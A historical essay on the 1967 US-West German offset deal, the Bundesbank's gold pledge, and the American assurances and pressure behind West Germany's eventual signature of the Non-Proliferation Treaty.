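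The departing units would be based in the United States and take turns in Germany. This was a version of the "dual basing" that Bator had mentioned in 1966 as a cheaper way to defend Europe, with airlift making up for distance. Schwartz thinks the units stayed committed to NATO for the sake of appearances, which seems a little harsh, since the minute did include a promise to bring them back. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1968) quotes a further offer to negotiate a plan for NATO countries, under which the Americans would send the units back during a period of political tension, and no later than when NATO's supreme commander declared "military vigilance", an early stage of alert, in central Europe. Nine months after the agreement, the two governments had not yet negotiated this plan.

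Other Europeans had doubts. The Rome institute IAI (1967) recorded a conference at Fregene, Italy, in the week after the agreement. One speaker called the withdrawals "neither disastrous nor basically wrong", but he complained that the West had reduced its forces without any assurance that the Soviet Union would do the same, and he expected more cuts to follow. Bator had raised the objection about Soviet reciprocity in 1966.

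The British bargained hard to the end. McCloy wrote to Johnson that the instincts of the president's Fredericksburg Germans had shown from time to time, but he was not sure the "subtler but still acquisitive instincts of the British" were any less formidable.

The $500 million equaled about seven months of the garrison's foreign exchange cost, at the $850 million a year that McNamara had forecast. It was also a loan, and the United States would have to repay it. The State Department's summary concludes that the agreement avoided dramatic troop reductions "at some expense to American economic interests". Bator told Johnson that it amounted to "negotiating the world onto a dollar standard". The two verdicts differ largely in how much weight they give to the promise about gold.

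### Why the gold promise mattered more than arms purchases

Karl Blessing, the Bundesbank's president, made the pledge in a letter to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It became known as the "Blessing Brief" (*Brief* is German for "letter"). In the German text published by Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, a business news service, Blessing politely argued that changes in the Bundesbank's reserves reflected Germany's whole balance of payments, of which American troops' spending and German arms purchases were only two items. He added that the reserves had, on balance, hardly changed in recent years. Erhard had made much the same case to his party in 1966.

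Blessing also reminded the Americans that in recent years the Bundesbank had not exchanged dollars from German surpluses for gold from the US Treasury. Its gold holdings had grown mainly because the International Monetary Fund sold it gold for marks, which the fund needed to lend to other countries. Blessing's promise not to buy gold therefore committed the Bundesbank to an existing practice. It was still a real concession, because Schiller had suggested to Kiesinger as recently as January that Bonn should copy de Gaulle, and Washington could not know how long the practice would otherwise last.

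Early in 1969, *Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff* told Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, that the gold commitment was "by far the most important part" of the package. The commitment did not improve the American balance-of-payments statistics, Bergsten wrote, but it sharply reduced the constraints that the deficit placed on the United States.

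A German order for $100 million of American aircraft would bring back $100 million once. If the German air force would have bought the aircraft anyway, the offset agreement brought back nothing extra, and Bergsten thought this was true of the early purchases. The Bundesbank's promise not to exchange its dollars for gold covered far more money. If West Germany earned $1 billion more abroad in a year than it spent there, the Bundesbank would gain another billion dollars, enough to claim nearly 890 tonnes of American gold at $35 an ounce. The promise applied whether the dollars came from rent paid by American soldiers or from Volkswagens sold in America.

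The promise also suited Bonn because it cost the budget nothing. Bergsten found no evidence that the Germans were seriously unhappy with this part of the deal. But when the Americans later asked them to pay some of the garrison's local bills directly, they regarded the request as politically indefensible. It reminded them of the costs they had borne under the occupation.

Members of Congress watched the balance-of-payments figures, which the gold promise left unchanged. Bergsten noted that arms purchases counted by convention as true offsets even when they brought no real gain. The securities improved the figures, but many critics said they only postponed the problem. Johnson needed something to show the Senate and something to protect the dollar, and no single German payment did both well.

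Bator's talk of a dollar standard was too hopeful. West Germany was only one of many holders of dollars, and in March 1968 a rush to buy gold set off a new crisis. Holding dollars also became riskier for the Bundesbank, because in November 1968 American officials explicitly urged Bonn to raise the value of the mark, which would have reduced the value in marks of the bank's dollars.

The promise also gave Bonn some leverage. Bergsten warned that if Washington insisted on "real" payments, such as more weapons orders or direct support costs, the Germans might go back on the gold commitment. If they began to buy American gold, he thought, there would be massive pressure in the United States to withdraw the troops. The settlement did not last long. By 1969 the garrison cost nearly $1 billion a year, Bonn was offering to offset about three-quarters of it, and the two governments were again arguing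 about which payments should count.

### Was the treaty part of the bargain?

Troops, money and the treaty all came up in one conversation on 26 April 1967, two days before the minute, when Johnson was in Bonn for Adenauer's funeral. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between President Johnson and Chancellor Kiesinger* (1967), Kiesinger raised his worries about the treaty and the withdrawal of American forces. Johnson complained about the cost of the troops and about criticism in the German press, and said he wanted a "different relationship with the Soviet Union". Kiesinger almost certainly knew that Johnson, who was deciding how many soldiers would stay, also wanted the treaty. But the Wilson Center's summary mentions no offer or threat linking the troops to the treaty.

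American officials were open with one another about the link between troops and money. Johnson stated it to McCloy, and Bergsten wrote in 1969 that the previous administration had tied troop levels "explicitly" to German payments. Bergsten recommended using Washington's military leverage over Bonn to obtain German support for the new reserve asset, more flexible exchange rates, a higher mark and continued restraint on gold. He did not mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which West Germany had still not signed. This omission is only moderate evidence that Washington had no standing policy of trading troops for a signature, because monetary policy was his field and another official might have listed other aims. Still, he was discussing the uses of the troops in general, and such a policy would have been relevant to his advice.

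Bergsten also told Kissinger that dropping the link between troops and payments would go a long way to restore the credibility of the American commitment, including in Soviet eyes. This bears on the treaty indirectly, because a country that gave up nuclear weapons for good had to trust American protection. The link could therefore feed German doubts about the treaty even without an American threat about the treaty itself.

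By December 1967 Bonn wanted renewed assurance that the rotating units would return. On 17 January 1968 George Springsteen, a State Department official, told von Staden that the pledge to return the troops was unconditional. Von Staden, the embassy counsellor who had also carried Bonn's questions about the treaty to ACDA, said he was satisfied and would report this to Bonn. The next day the United States and the Soviet Union presented their complete draft treaty in Geneva.

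## What security assurances did Washington offer Bonn?

The pledge von Staden received in January 1968 concerned troops. Bonn had also been asking for promises about nuclear weapons for more than a year. The Americans found these harder to give, because any promise clear enough to satisfy West Germany might provoke the Soviet Union into contradicting it.

A security assurance is a promise by a nuclear power to protect a state without nuclear weapons, or not to use such weapons against it. It can reward a state for giving up the bomb, since a country with a reliable protector needs it less. It also gives the protector leverage. Nobody can test the promise until a war starts, so its value depends on how much the protected country trusts it. The protector can strengthen that trust by adding soldiers or sharing its war plans. It can also weaken it by leaving the promise vague or by hinting, as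 McNamara did in 1966, that it might withdraw soldiers.

West Germany had had an American guarantee since it joined NATO in 1955, so signing the treaty would bring it no new protection. According to the ACDA history released by the U.S. Department of State, McGhee told Brandt on 10 January 1967 that he could not see what Washington could add to the NATO guarantee, the 7,000 warheads in Germany and the German seat on the Nuclear Planning Group. Two weeks later Rusk told the Italian ambassador that the Germans understood they would break up NATO if they went nuclear. He was not threatening Bonn, but his remark shows why the guarantee also put pressure on West Germany, which could not build a bomb without risking the alliance that protected it.

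### What Bonn feared

"Nuclear blackmail" meant a Soviet threat of a nuclear strike to extract a concession. When Brandt visited Washington in February 1967, Rusk told him that this should not trouble the NATO allies or Japan, though he admitted that it was a real problem for India, which had no nuclear protector. His answer assumed that the Americans would stay in Europe. The second volume of the State Department's history records that a year later West Germany's National Defence Council, a cabinet committee, still worried about blackmail because it thought further allied troop withdrawals were inevitable.

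On 7 March 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a general assurance for non-nuclear states, which the United Nations Security Council endorsed in June in Resolution 255. The three powers promised to seek immediate action by the council if a non-nuclear party to the treaty was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. This was of little use to Bonn, because the Soviet Union was the power it feared and could veto any such action.

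Bonn also feared that the treaty would outlast NATO. From 1969 any member could leave the alliance on a year's notice, but the American draft of April 1967 gave the non-proliferation treaty no end date. West Germany might therefore lose American protection and still be bound not to build a bomb.

When Humphrey came to Bonn in early April 1967, Kiesinger stressed a third danger, that the treaty would create an obligation to the Soviet Union. He complained that Kosygin had said in London that the Germans would have to sign whether they liked it or not. Once they had signed, Moscow could accuse them of violating the treaty through a NATO exercise, a step towards European union or a civilian reactor, and Bonn would have to defend itself against a superpower's interpretation of the text.

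This worry became more concrete in 1968, during talks between Bonn and Moscow on renouncing the use of force. The Soviets proposed a declaration in which West Germany would give up even "indirect access" to nuclear weapons, but offered to drop the clause if Bonn joined the treaty. German officials saw this as a trap, because Moscow read the treaty more strictly than Washington did and might use either document as leverage over NATO's defences and German civilian nuclear work.

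### How far did the American interpretations protect Bonn?

Rusk seemed at first to share the German wish for clarity. On 29 December 1966 he told Knappstein that there should be a common interpretation of the treaty and he saw no point in one that "only serves to conceal differences", according to the U.S. Department of State's record. On 13 January Meeker, the legal adviser, assured Knappstein that the Nuclear Planning Group could keep discussing strategy and planning the use of nuclear weapons.

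By April these explanations had become six numbered points, which the State Department attached to its briefing paper for Johnson's trip to Germany. Most of the points restated McGhee's December 1966 explanations about NATO's existing arrangements and a European federation.

The assurance from Washington that mattered most for West Germany's defence was that deploying American warheads there involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would cease to apply. NATO planned to release some of these warheads to German units if war came, which looked very much like the transfer that Article I forbade. In February 1967 Foster told the Japanese ambassador more bluntly that "all bets would be off" if a nuclear power took part in an armed attack that made the use of nuclear weapons imminent. He said the Soviets had not disputed this.

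German lawyers wanted more than oral explanations. In a note of 3 February 1967, Bonn argued that the interpretations must have the same binding force as the obligations they explained, for example through an exchange of notes. Having them entered in the Senate's records would not be enough under international law. The Americans should also notify Moscow officially, so that it could not later claim to have understood something else. For these interpretations Bonn did not insist on Soviet consent, but it wanted binding Soviet statements on four other matters:

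- that nobody could interfere improperly with German nuclear research and industry
- that nobody could obstruct German cooperation with other countries on peaceful uses
- that Moscow had no veto over European integration in foreign policy and defence
- that western Europe could still have a nuclear anti-missile system

Foster had already ruled out the last of these. In January he had told Knappstein that the treaty recognised no purely defensive nuclear weapon.

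The Americans met part of the request. When Brandt asked on 8 February for a letter of interpretation, Foster promised a formal note that the Soviets could see. Rusk added that Washington would not agree to any treaty language that it had not first circulated to the NATO allies. Rusk's promise was only spoken and covered only procedure, but it addressed what had gone wrong in the autumn of 1966. Foster also said that a country could object to the nationalities of the inspectors sent to it, which eased the German fear that eastern Europeans would use inspections for industrial espionage.

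The Americans did not want to ask Moscow to agree to their reading. Foster thought they should say as little about it as possible, since the Soviets might tolerate a private interpretation but would have to answer a public one. The Soviet diplomat Grinevsky confirmed this in Geneva that February, saying that the Americans could have their own opinions on the European option but that Moscow would have to reject any they stated publicly. An American delegate warned him that a public rejection would wreck the whole project.

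Rusk told Brandt in Bonn on 26 April that Foster's latest meeting with the Soviets had shown "substantial differences" over what Articles I and II meant for European unity, according to the Office of the Historian's record. At a meeting with Foster on 28 April, Roshchin made no comment on the American interpretations, and Washington treated his silence as sufficient. Bonn accepted this approach too, since Brandt had agreed with Rusk not to ask Moscow for its opinion, although Kiesinger had said publicly in March that his government must be certain of the Soviet interpretation.

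Roshchin tested this arrangement in early 1968, when he told the Geneva conference that the two articles covered every possible recipient of nuclear weapons, including multilateral organisations. Bonn asked Washington to contradict him in the General Assembly. ACDA resisted, because the Americans could hardly give their own interpretation while denying the Soviets theirs. McGhee wanted to publish the interpretations early to calm the Christian Democrats in parliament, but Washington held them back until the Senate considered the treaty that summer.

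The interpretations bound the United States fairly tightly, at least politically, because the Senate would approve the treaty on the understanding that they were correct. Rusk also said repeatedly that there would be no treaty if Moscow denied them, which gave the Soviets a good reason to keep quiet until the treaty was in force. After that, the threat would lose most of its power. The Soviet Union had accepted nothing in writing, so Bonn could show at most that Moscow had known the American view and had not objected.

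### What did Humphrey and Johnson promise?

According to the US Embassy Bonn (1967) telegram, Vice President Humphrey told Kiesinger that there should be "some right of succession" to British and French weapons if a united Europe came about, and that this option must be clearly established. He also promised full American cooperation on civilian nuclear technology and offered to put that in an agreement. His wording on Europe was looser than that of the official interpretations, which required a full federation and were the only text Bonn could rely on.

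The Wilson Center's summary of Johnson's talk with Kiesinger on 26 April records grievances on both sides but no new assurance. Brandt told Rusk the same day that Johnson had recently mentioned his difficulty at home in keeping the United States engaged in Europe. The difficulty was real, but hearing about it can hardly have reassured a government that was about to renounce nuclear weapons.

Rusk gave the more useful assurance that day. Brandt had suggested limiting the treaty to about five years, and Rusk conceded that changes in NATO might affect a treaty without an end date. But he saw no reason why a change that damaged the alliance's ability to protect its members could not count as an "extraordinary event" that allowed a state to withdraw. This assurance mattered because the withdrawal clause covered only events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty, and Moscow could have argued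 that the end of a military alliance was unrelated.

The clause let each state judge whether such an event had occurred, so Bonn did not strictly need Rusk's permission. His reading would still make it harder for Washington to accuse West Germany of bad faith if it left the treaty. But leaving would not protect West Germany quickly, because it would need up to two years to make the material for a bomb and the danger would begin as soon as the alliance failed.

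Kiesinger and Brandt visited Washington on 15 and 16 August. In *Remarks of the President and Chancellor Kiesinger Reporting to the Press* (1967), Johnson said that he and Kiesinger had spent about two hours alone with their interpreters. He said they wanted the alliance's strength to remain "unimpaired" and were "very anxious" to maintain their troop deployments and commitments. The *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Chancellor Kiesinger of Germany* (1967) expressed confidence that regular, frank talks would strengthen trust between the two countries.

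Johnson's public statement that he was anxious to maintain deployments was harder to take back than a private one, but it committed him to very little. It did not specify how many soldiers would stay in Germany or for how long. He had given Erhard a similar public assurance in 1965, and less than two years later he agreed to bring home a division.

### Why 25 years?

Italy and Japan, like West Germany, wanted a chance to reconsider the treaty after five years. Knappstein argued that nobody could foresee what technology would make possible. He suggested that in eight years builders might use a small nuclear charge to dig the foundations of a house, and West Germany would be unable to benefit. He also disputed that every country would start making bombs as soon as the treaty expired.

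The Americans objected that if the treaty lasted only five years, every country able to build a bomb would have to guess whether its neighbours were preparing one for the day it ended, and the safe course would be to prepare one too. Rusk told the Italian ambassador that a five-year term would produce "eight-month pregnancies and a crop of nuclear powers", and Foster said that Moscow would never accept it.

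Johnson's briefing paper reported that Kiesinger might need a treaty limited to about 15 years to win over his party. The draft of January 1968 set the term at 25 years. This was closer to Bonn's wishes than an unlimited treaty, but still long enough to keep near-nuclear states from planning for its end. A government spokesman in Bonn called the term "rather long". Baron Guttenberg, Kiesinger's parliamentary state secretary, told a defence conference in Munich that February that it was more than eternity.

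Speier attended the conference and described it in his *Trip report* (1968). He was irritated that Guttenberg said so little about what Bonn had already won. Johnson had personally overruled Foster and his deputy in Germany's favour, by Speier's estimate two or three times, and Schnippenkoetter considered the improved text a major achievement of his own. Wilson joked that German objections had led to 52 amendments, and Brandt corrected the number to 25. The table shows how Bonn's main requests fared.

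| What Bonn wanted | What it got | Where Washington put it |
|---|---|---|
| The right to civilian nuclear technology in the articles, not just the preamble | Granted | Treaty text |
| Flexible rules on amendments | An amendment binds only states that ratify it | Treaty text |
| Less intrusive inspection, using instruments at key points | Support for the principle | Preamble |
| A term of 5 or perhaps 15 years | 25 years, then a conference on extension | Treaty text |
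| Freedom for NATO's nuclear planning and deployments | Granted | American interpretations |
| Damage to NATO's guarantee as a ground for withdrawal | Accepted | Rusk's spoken word, then a diplomatic reply |
| Binding Soviet statements on how Moscow read the treaty | Refused | Nowhere |
| A nuclear anti-missile system for western Europe | Refused | Nowhere |

Bonn got firm legal language mostly on industry and procedure, where Moscow had less at stake. On defence it had to rely on American explanations, because writing them into the treaty would have forced the Soviets either to accept NATO's nuclear arrangements openly or to reject the text.

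### A voice in the use of nuclear weapons

In February 1968 Duckwitz asked for a guarantee that did not depend on how anyone interpreted the treaty. He wanted Johnson, on signing it, to make a "solemn declaration" that the United States was determined to keep nuclear and conventional forces ready to defend Europe for as long as the allies needed and wanted them. The declaration would supplement the interpretations that Washington presented to Moscow and the Senate.

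Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, replied in March. He repeated that any fundamental change in the NATO guarantee would justify withdrawal from the NPT, which turned Rusk's earlier suggestion into a considered official position. But he feared that such a declaration might make people think Washington expected NATO to end soon, and he said that the guarantees Duckwitz wanted would be hard to provide without a new treaty. Instead he offered to have the United States strongly reaffirm its existing NATO commitments when it signed the NPT.

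The Germans told him in May that this did not meet their concern, because reaffirming the North Atlantic Treaty would mean only that the United States would honour it while it remained a member. Bonn wanted the president to say that he considered it necessary to maintain the alliance. Even that would not have bound his successor, and Johnson had less than nine months left in office. Birrenbach, who was trying to win over his fellow Christian Democrats, raised the possibility of ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a reservation that NATO's dissolution would be grounds for withdrawal. Rusk suggested a Bundestag resolution instead, which would make the point at home without inviting other countries to add reservations too.

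Bonn got further with a request about the use of nuclear weapons. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of how NATO would have decided to use them, describes Bonn's 1967 proposal. Washington would tell Bonn immediately if NATO's supreme commander asked to use nuclear weapons from or on German soil selectively, meaning in limited strikes rather than an all-out nuclear war. The two governments would consult before any release. Any order for German units to use such weapons selectively would also need Bonn's confirmation, even if it came from the supreme commander.

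Johnson received a memorandum on the proposals on 16 March 1968. According to the U.S. State Department's summary, he approved consultation arrangements that month which would satisfy German requests for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field".

These arrangements gave Bonn a right to be consulted before a nuclear strike on its own territory, but no right to prevent one. Britain had a stronger agreement, which required the president and prime minister to decide jointly before American forces used nuclear weapons from British bases.

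Bonn had reasons not to press for a full veto. If the Germans could stop a launch, other allies might demand the same power, and deterrence would weaken if Moscow thought NATO would never agree in time. Delay could also let Soviet forces get deep into West Germany before NATO used its nuclear weapons, which would then explode among the population they were meant to protect. The Germans therefore wanted to influence the decision without slowing it down. They could expect little consultation in a sudden Soviet nuclear attack, since NATO had accepted in 1962 that there would be almost no time for it.

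The consultation arrangement was probably the most useful of the assurances, because it specified what the American government should do in a particular situation. Still, only the president could release the weapons, and Bonn later sought further reassurance from Nixon. By one account, the National Defence Council decided on 15 March, the day before the memorandum reached Johnson, that the latest version of the treaty was acceptable if Washington clarified the European option and issued a declaration against blackmail. Schnippenkoetter denied that the council had decided anything so definite. The dates suggest that the talks on consultation may have helped improve the mood in Bonn, but there is no sign that Washington offered the arrangement in return for a signature.

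### Czechoslovakia

By the summer of 1968 Brandt thought the American assurances were enough for Bonn to sign the treaty. In his *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1968), dated 15 July, he proposed signing in Washington, London and Moscow in early autumn. He pointed out that the American interpretations were now public and that Bonn could quickly clear up any that needed further explanation.

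The Soviet government claimed a right to intervene in West Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the United Nations Charter, which made exceptions for measures against the enemy states of the Second World War. Opponents of the treaty raised the new objection that its preamble referred to the Charter without reservation. Brandt considered the two articles obsolete and warned that refusing to sign because of them would give them new importance and show massive mistrust of the United States.

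Soviet troops and their allies invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968. Brandt had argued that signing the treaty would help West Germany's policy of détente, and especially the Czechs. After Moscow used force against one of its own allies, its claim to a right of intervention in West Germany looked much less like an obsolete legal point. In September the State Department declared publicly that Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter gave the Soviet Union no right to intervene there by force. This answered a specific Soviet claim more clearly than most of the earlier assurances to Bonn, but it came only after the invasion.

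The invasion of Czechoslovakia made the American guarantee more valuable to Bonn, since it showed what Soviet forces in central Europe might do. It also made the guarantee somewhat more believable. In the first half of 1968 NATO had been discussing mutual force reductions with Moscow. That November key members promised to improve their forces instead, and the alliance warned that further Soviet interventions would cause an international crisis with grave consequences.

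But the Germans' doubts about the treaty had always concerned the Soviet Union as well as the United States, because Bonn would be making its promise to both. Neither more American troops nor better consultation could ease their doubts about the Soviets. In April 1967 the chancellor had called an obligation to Moscow his main political problem, and he could hardly sign one while Soviet tanks stood in Prague.

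West Germany did not sign that autumn. The invasion was probably the main reason, though Brandt's letter shows that delay was likely anyway. Some politicians already wanted to wait for the American presidential election, and he feared that the question would drag on into West Germany's own campaign in 1969. The Senate did not approve the treaty until March of that year, so Washington could hardly complain about German slowness. A Foreign Office note of 15 April, *Aufzeichnung von Ruete* (1969), refers to messages about the treaty to and from the embassy in Washington the previous December and in March. The Germans were still working through the treaty's terms with the Americans two and a half years after the first draft of Article I.

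## Did American pressure make West Germany sign the treaty?

In June 1969 Kiesinger put off a decision on the treaty until after the September election. West Germany signed on 28 November, when Brandt had been chancellor for just over five weeks. The United States also had a new president, Richard Nixon, so the timing alone does not show why West Germany decided to sign.

Scholars disagree about why West Germany signed. Some point to alliance coercion, in which a protector makes an ally give something up by threatening to reduce or withdraw protection. Others point to superpower collusion, in which rival great powers cooperate to keep other states, including their own allies, from gaining a capability. A third group thinks politicians in Bonn signed mainly because it suited their own aims. More than one of these accounts could be partly true, but each implies different evidence in the historical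 record.

| Explanation | When Bonn should sign | What the documents should contain | Difference between the German parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance coercion | Soon after a serious American threat | Threats tying protection to the signature, and German papers that weigh them | Small, since every government needed American protection |
| Superpower collusion | Once Washington and Moscow agree and enforce their agreement | Each superpower answering to the other for its allies | Small |
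| German choice | When the government in Bonn or its aims change | German papers that weigh isolation, relations with the East and trade | Large |

### The case for coercion

Many theories about alliances and nuclear weapons start from reassurance, the idea that a country with a reliable protector does not need its own nuclear weapons. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) uses the history of West Germany from 1954 to 1969 as evidence that reassurance may not be enough.

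As Miller (2016) sets out the argument in *Article Review 50*, a country in a dangerous position has reason to want a bomb as well as a guarantee, because it can never be certain that its protector will stay. To stop it from getting one, the protector has to threaten to leave and also promise to keep protecting it if it gives up its nuclear plans. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces. West Germany, with the Soviet army on its border and no nuclear weapons of its own, was about as dependent as an ally could be.

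Miller thinks this explains something that reassurance cannot. During the Cold War, twelve of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway, and several of them had large American garrisons and American warheads on their soil. But he asks how much assurance has to accompany the threat. Johnson kept the troops in West Germany and offered Bonn a say in nuclear planning, yet by Gerzhoy's own account the end of the Multilateral Force made the Germans consider nuclear weapons again. Miller also wonders why an ally would begin seeking nuclear weapons if it could foresee the threat. He suggests that the United States did not gain a reputation for punishing countries that sought them until the 1970s.

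The theory fits some of the earlier history well. Kennedy talked in 1962 of pulling out of Europe if Germany started a weapons programme, and by 1966 ministers in Bonn had learned that McNamara would talk of withdrawing troops over money. Gerzhoy also credits heavy American pressure for a change in Kiesinger, who denounced the superpowers in February 1967 but later that year privately assured the Americans that he would not stand in the treaty's way. But Kiesinger had found the public outcry useful for bargaining, and the Americans improved the text during 1967. He would probably have softened his tone anyway once he had got some of what he wanted.

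A larger difficulty is that the theory concerns countries that want the bomb, and by the late 1960s there was little sign that West Germany did. It had joined France and Italy in a secret weapons project in 1957, but de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power. In March 1969 French officials warned the British that the Germans wanted a national nuclear force. According to Bollfrass's *Strategic Gossip*, the British spent months reviewing every indicator they had and found no evidence of a military programme. They thought West Germany would find it technically difficult to run one and was "extremely unlikely" to want to.

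Bollfrass complains that political scientists cannot agree on whether West Germany ever pursued the bomb. He thinks those who say it did have combined plausible intentions from the 1950s with the reactors and fuel plants of a decade later, and have mistaken projects with allies for a wish for a national weapon. The National Interest's *To Go Nuclear or Not* similarly argues that Bonn wanted more influence over NATO's weapons without becoming a nuclear power itself.

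If that is right, the Americans of 1967 to 1969 had no weapons programme to stop. They wanted West Germany to sign a promise not to start one, and threatening to abandon the country was a poor way to get it. Bonn could believe that Washington would leave over a German bomb, which would have been a disaster for American policy, but few Germans would have believed that the United States would give up the front line in Europe because a coalition government was taking too long over a treaty.

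### What the Americans said to the Germans

Washington had already got Bonn to sign one nuclear treaty that the Americans had negotiated with Moscow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was open to every state, and West German leaders feared that East Germany would use its signature to gain recognition. They signed anyway, so Johnson had some reason to expect them to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty too.

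The strongest evidence for a threat over the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes from a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, the Christian Democrats' parliamentary leader, who had come as Kiesinger's envoy. According to the American record, Rostow said that Germany had to depend on collective security. If it refused to sign and decided to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, he said, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and enter a period "during which you might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy concludes that from then on West German leaders were under pressure they could not withstand.

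Rostow's language was harsh, but his warning applied only if West Germany both refused to sign and built a bomb, and nobody in the government was proposing to build one. Barzel does not seem to have thought the warning very important, since he left it out of his memorandum to Kiesinger reporting the conversation. He may have passed it on in person, and he controlled many of the votes that a signature would need, but West Germany did not sign for another 21 months.

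Rusk met Strauss on 23 July 1968, three weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The historian Tsuyoshi Goroku notes that scholars cite this meeting as evidence of coercion (Goroku (2018), *West Germany's Signature of the NPT*). At the time, the Johnson administration was warning Bonn that delay would cause a bad reaction in both western and eastern countries. The warning was a form of pressure, but it was a prediction of how others would behave and did not commit the United States to any action. Goroku thinks Johnson used both pressure and reassurance.

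Other historians emphasize persuasion. Jonas Schneider replied to Gerzhoy's article in Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016), *Correspondence*, published in *International Security*. Schneider and Lahti both point out that the Johnson administration considered a ruthless approach to Bonn but settled on "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". That choice did not rule out occasional blunt conversations, such as Rostow's with Barzel.

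Wilhelm Grewe, Bonn's ambassador to NATO and a determined opponent of the treaty, complained in Grewe (1968), *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty*, that the United States and Britain had pushed the treaty in the NATO Council "constantly and relentlessly", disregarding the interests of individual allies. He wrote that consultation had stopped at the decisive moments, above all in December 1966, and that the allies had then faced agreements already made with Moscow. West Germany and Italy, in his account, had stalled and asked for changes "until they finally accepted the pressure exerted upon them". He must have meant that they accepted the text, since neither had yet signed it.

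Grewe's account fits what happened to Article I. American pressure worked best where Washington could simply act, by settling the wording with the Soviets and then presenting it to the allies, but Washington could not sign the treaty for them.

Bonn might have resisted more easily alongside Japan and India, which also had nuclear industries and doubts about the treaty, since a common front among the hesitant states could have spread the blame for delay. But Brandt wrote to Kiesinger in July 1968, "We are remaining alone." The other doubtful states had their own concerns, he said, and none would declare its solidarity with Bonn. He expected others to regret any hesitation by Brazil, India, Japan or Sweden without thinking worse of those countries, but he warned that West German hesitation would revive a suspicion of Germans that had never quite gone away in the East or in parts of the West.

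Johnson wanted to press Bonn harder in his last months in office, and he believed he could use American ratification of the treaty as leverage. But on 11 October 1968 the Senate postponed its vote, citing the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the coming election, and by the end of November Johnson had given up on calling a special session. ACDA's director, Foster, advised the incoming administration that the treaty had lost momentum and that only American ratification could restore it. Goroku observes that Washington could hardly persuade other governments to join a treaty that it had itself put on hold.

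### What Bonn thought a refusal would cost

After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. The replies are the best available test of the argument that American pressure forced it to sign. They were secret, and the officials who wrote them had lived through two years of American arguments about troops and money. If they had believed that American soldiers might leave over the treaty, they would have had good reason to say so.

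The longest list of costs is in Hauber (1968), *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, the work of a specialist in the disarmament section who thought that refusal would be a mistake. He put the alliance first:

- Relations with the United States, "on whose protection we are relying", would come under severe strain, and a Republican president would not take a different view.
- Relations with Britain, Canada, the Scandinavian countries and the Low Countries would also suffer, and those who saw NATO partly as a means of taming Germany would gain influence.
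- West Germany would get no military freedom in return, because the 1954 ban on production would remain and its allies would apply it more strictly.

Hauber thought that the damage in the East would be at least as serious. The Soviet Union regarded the German signature as essential to better relations. It might refuse to ratify until Bonn joined, blame the Germans for the treaty's failure, and try to revive the four-power control of 1945. East Germany's reputation would grow.

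He also said that staying out of the treaty could disrupt West Germany's supply of reactor fuel, even if nobody threatened to cut it off. The treaty obliged its members to supply nuclear material only under inspection, and West Germany imported its reactor fuel from countries that meant to join. Those suppliers would probably not accept Euratom's own inspections. Bonn could avoid the worst disruption by taking part in an inspection agreement between Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency without signing the treaty, but Washington might not accept this.

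The concessions that Bonn had already won also made it harder to refuse to sign. The negotiators had adopted many German proposals, and states with similar interests could now accept the text. Hauber reasoned that other countries would therefore not understand a German refusal.

Schnippenkoetter, who had won many of those improvements, came to nearly the opposite view. In *Report No. 597 from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Geneva* (1968), he called the costs of not signing "objectively small". Apart from "a certain irritation among the Democrats", he expected no American reaction worth mentioning. He advised Bonn to keep the question open, explain that certain issues still needed work, and never name a date for a decision. Grewe went further and thought that NATO would be better off if the treaty failed. He believed that if the lack of a German signature brought it down, Bonn would face a "severe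 stress test" but would come through it, and that the disillusionment after Prague offered a good moment.

None of the three mentioned a withdrawal of American troops. Grewe and Schnippenkoetter wanted to stay out of the treaty, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Hauber had no such reason, and the loss of the garrison would have been his best argument, yet he wrote only of strain. His phrase about American protection shows that he had German dependence in mind, but these papers offer no stronger support for the idea of an American threat to abandon Germany.

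Hauber's and Grewe's views do support a weaker claim, that Washington would be one of many governments pressing West Germany to sign. Both expected that if the treaty came into force, this pressure would go on for years. Hauber doubted that West Germany could bear the consequences of holding out, and even Grewe admitted that they might become too severe.

### Nixon's instruction not to press

Nixon had asked the Senate to delay the treaty during his campaign, and he did not think much of it. He told his National Security Council on 29 January 1969 that people overrated treaties, and that a country that wanted nuclear weapons could simply break one. His national security adviser, Kissinger, had similar doubts. On 5 February Nixon nevertheless issued a directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 6, with three instructions:

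- The administration would go ahead with ratification.
- It would put no pressure on other governments to follow, West Germany's above all. In public it would deny any such intention and sound confident that they would join.
- It would offer no new defence commitments in connection with the treaty, because the Senate would not accept them.

Goroku makes a good case that the ban on pressure was a tactic in West Germany's case, though some historians have taken it for indifference. Only seven states had ratified the treaty by late January, the Soviet Union would not do so until Bonn signed, and Nixon wanted to open talks with Moscow on other weapons. But his officials feared that pushing the Germans would make the treaty an issue in their September election and delay the signature until afterwards. Nixon told the council he wanted to give the Germans time to agree among themselves. He also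 thought Kennedy and Johnson had damaged the alliance by ignoring European opinion, and he did not want to start with a quarrel. At a press conference on 4 March he said he had put no pressure on Germany in public or private and would not do so.

Kiesinger used the leeway the directive gave him to put off a decision. When he met Nixon in late February, he asked how German opinion could accept the treaty while Moscow claimed a right to intervene in West Germany. A poll that March found 43 per cent of West Germans in favour of the treaty and 29 per cent against. Even among supporters of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian ally, 40 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against, which suggests that public opinion was not his main difficulty.

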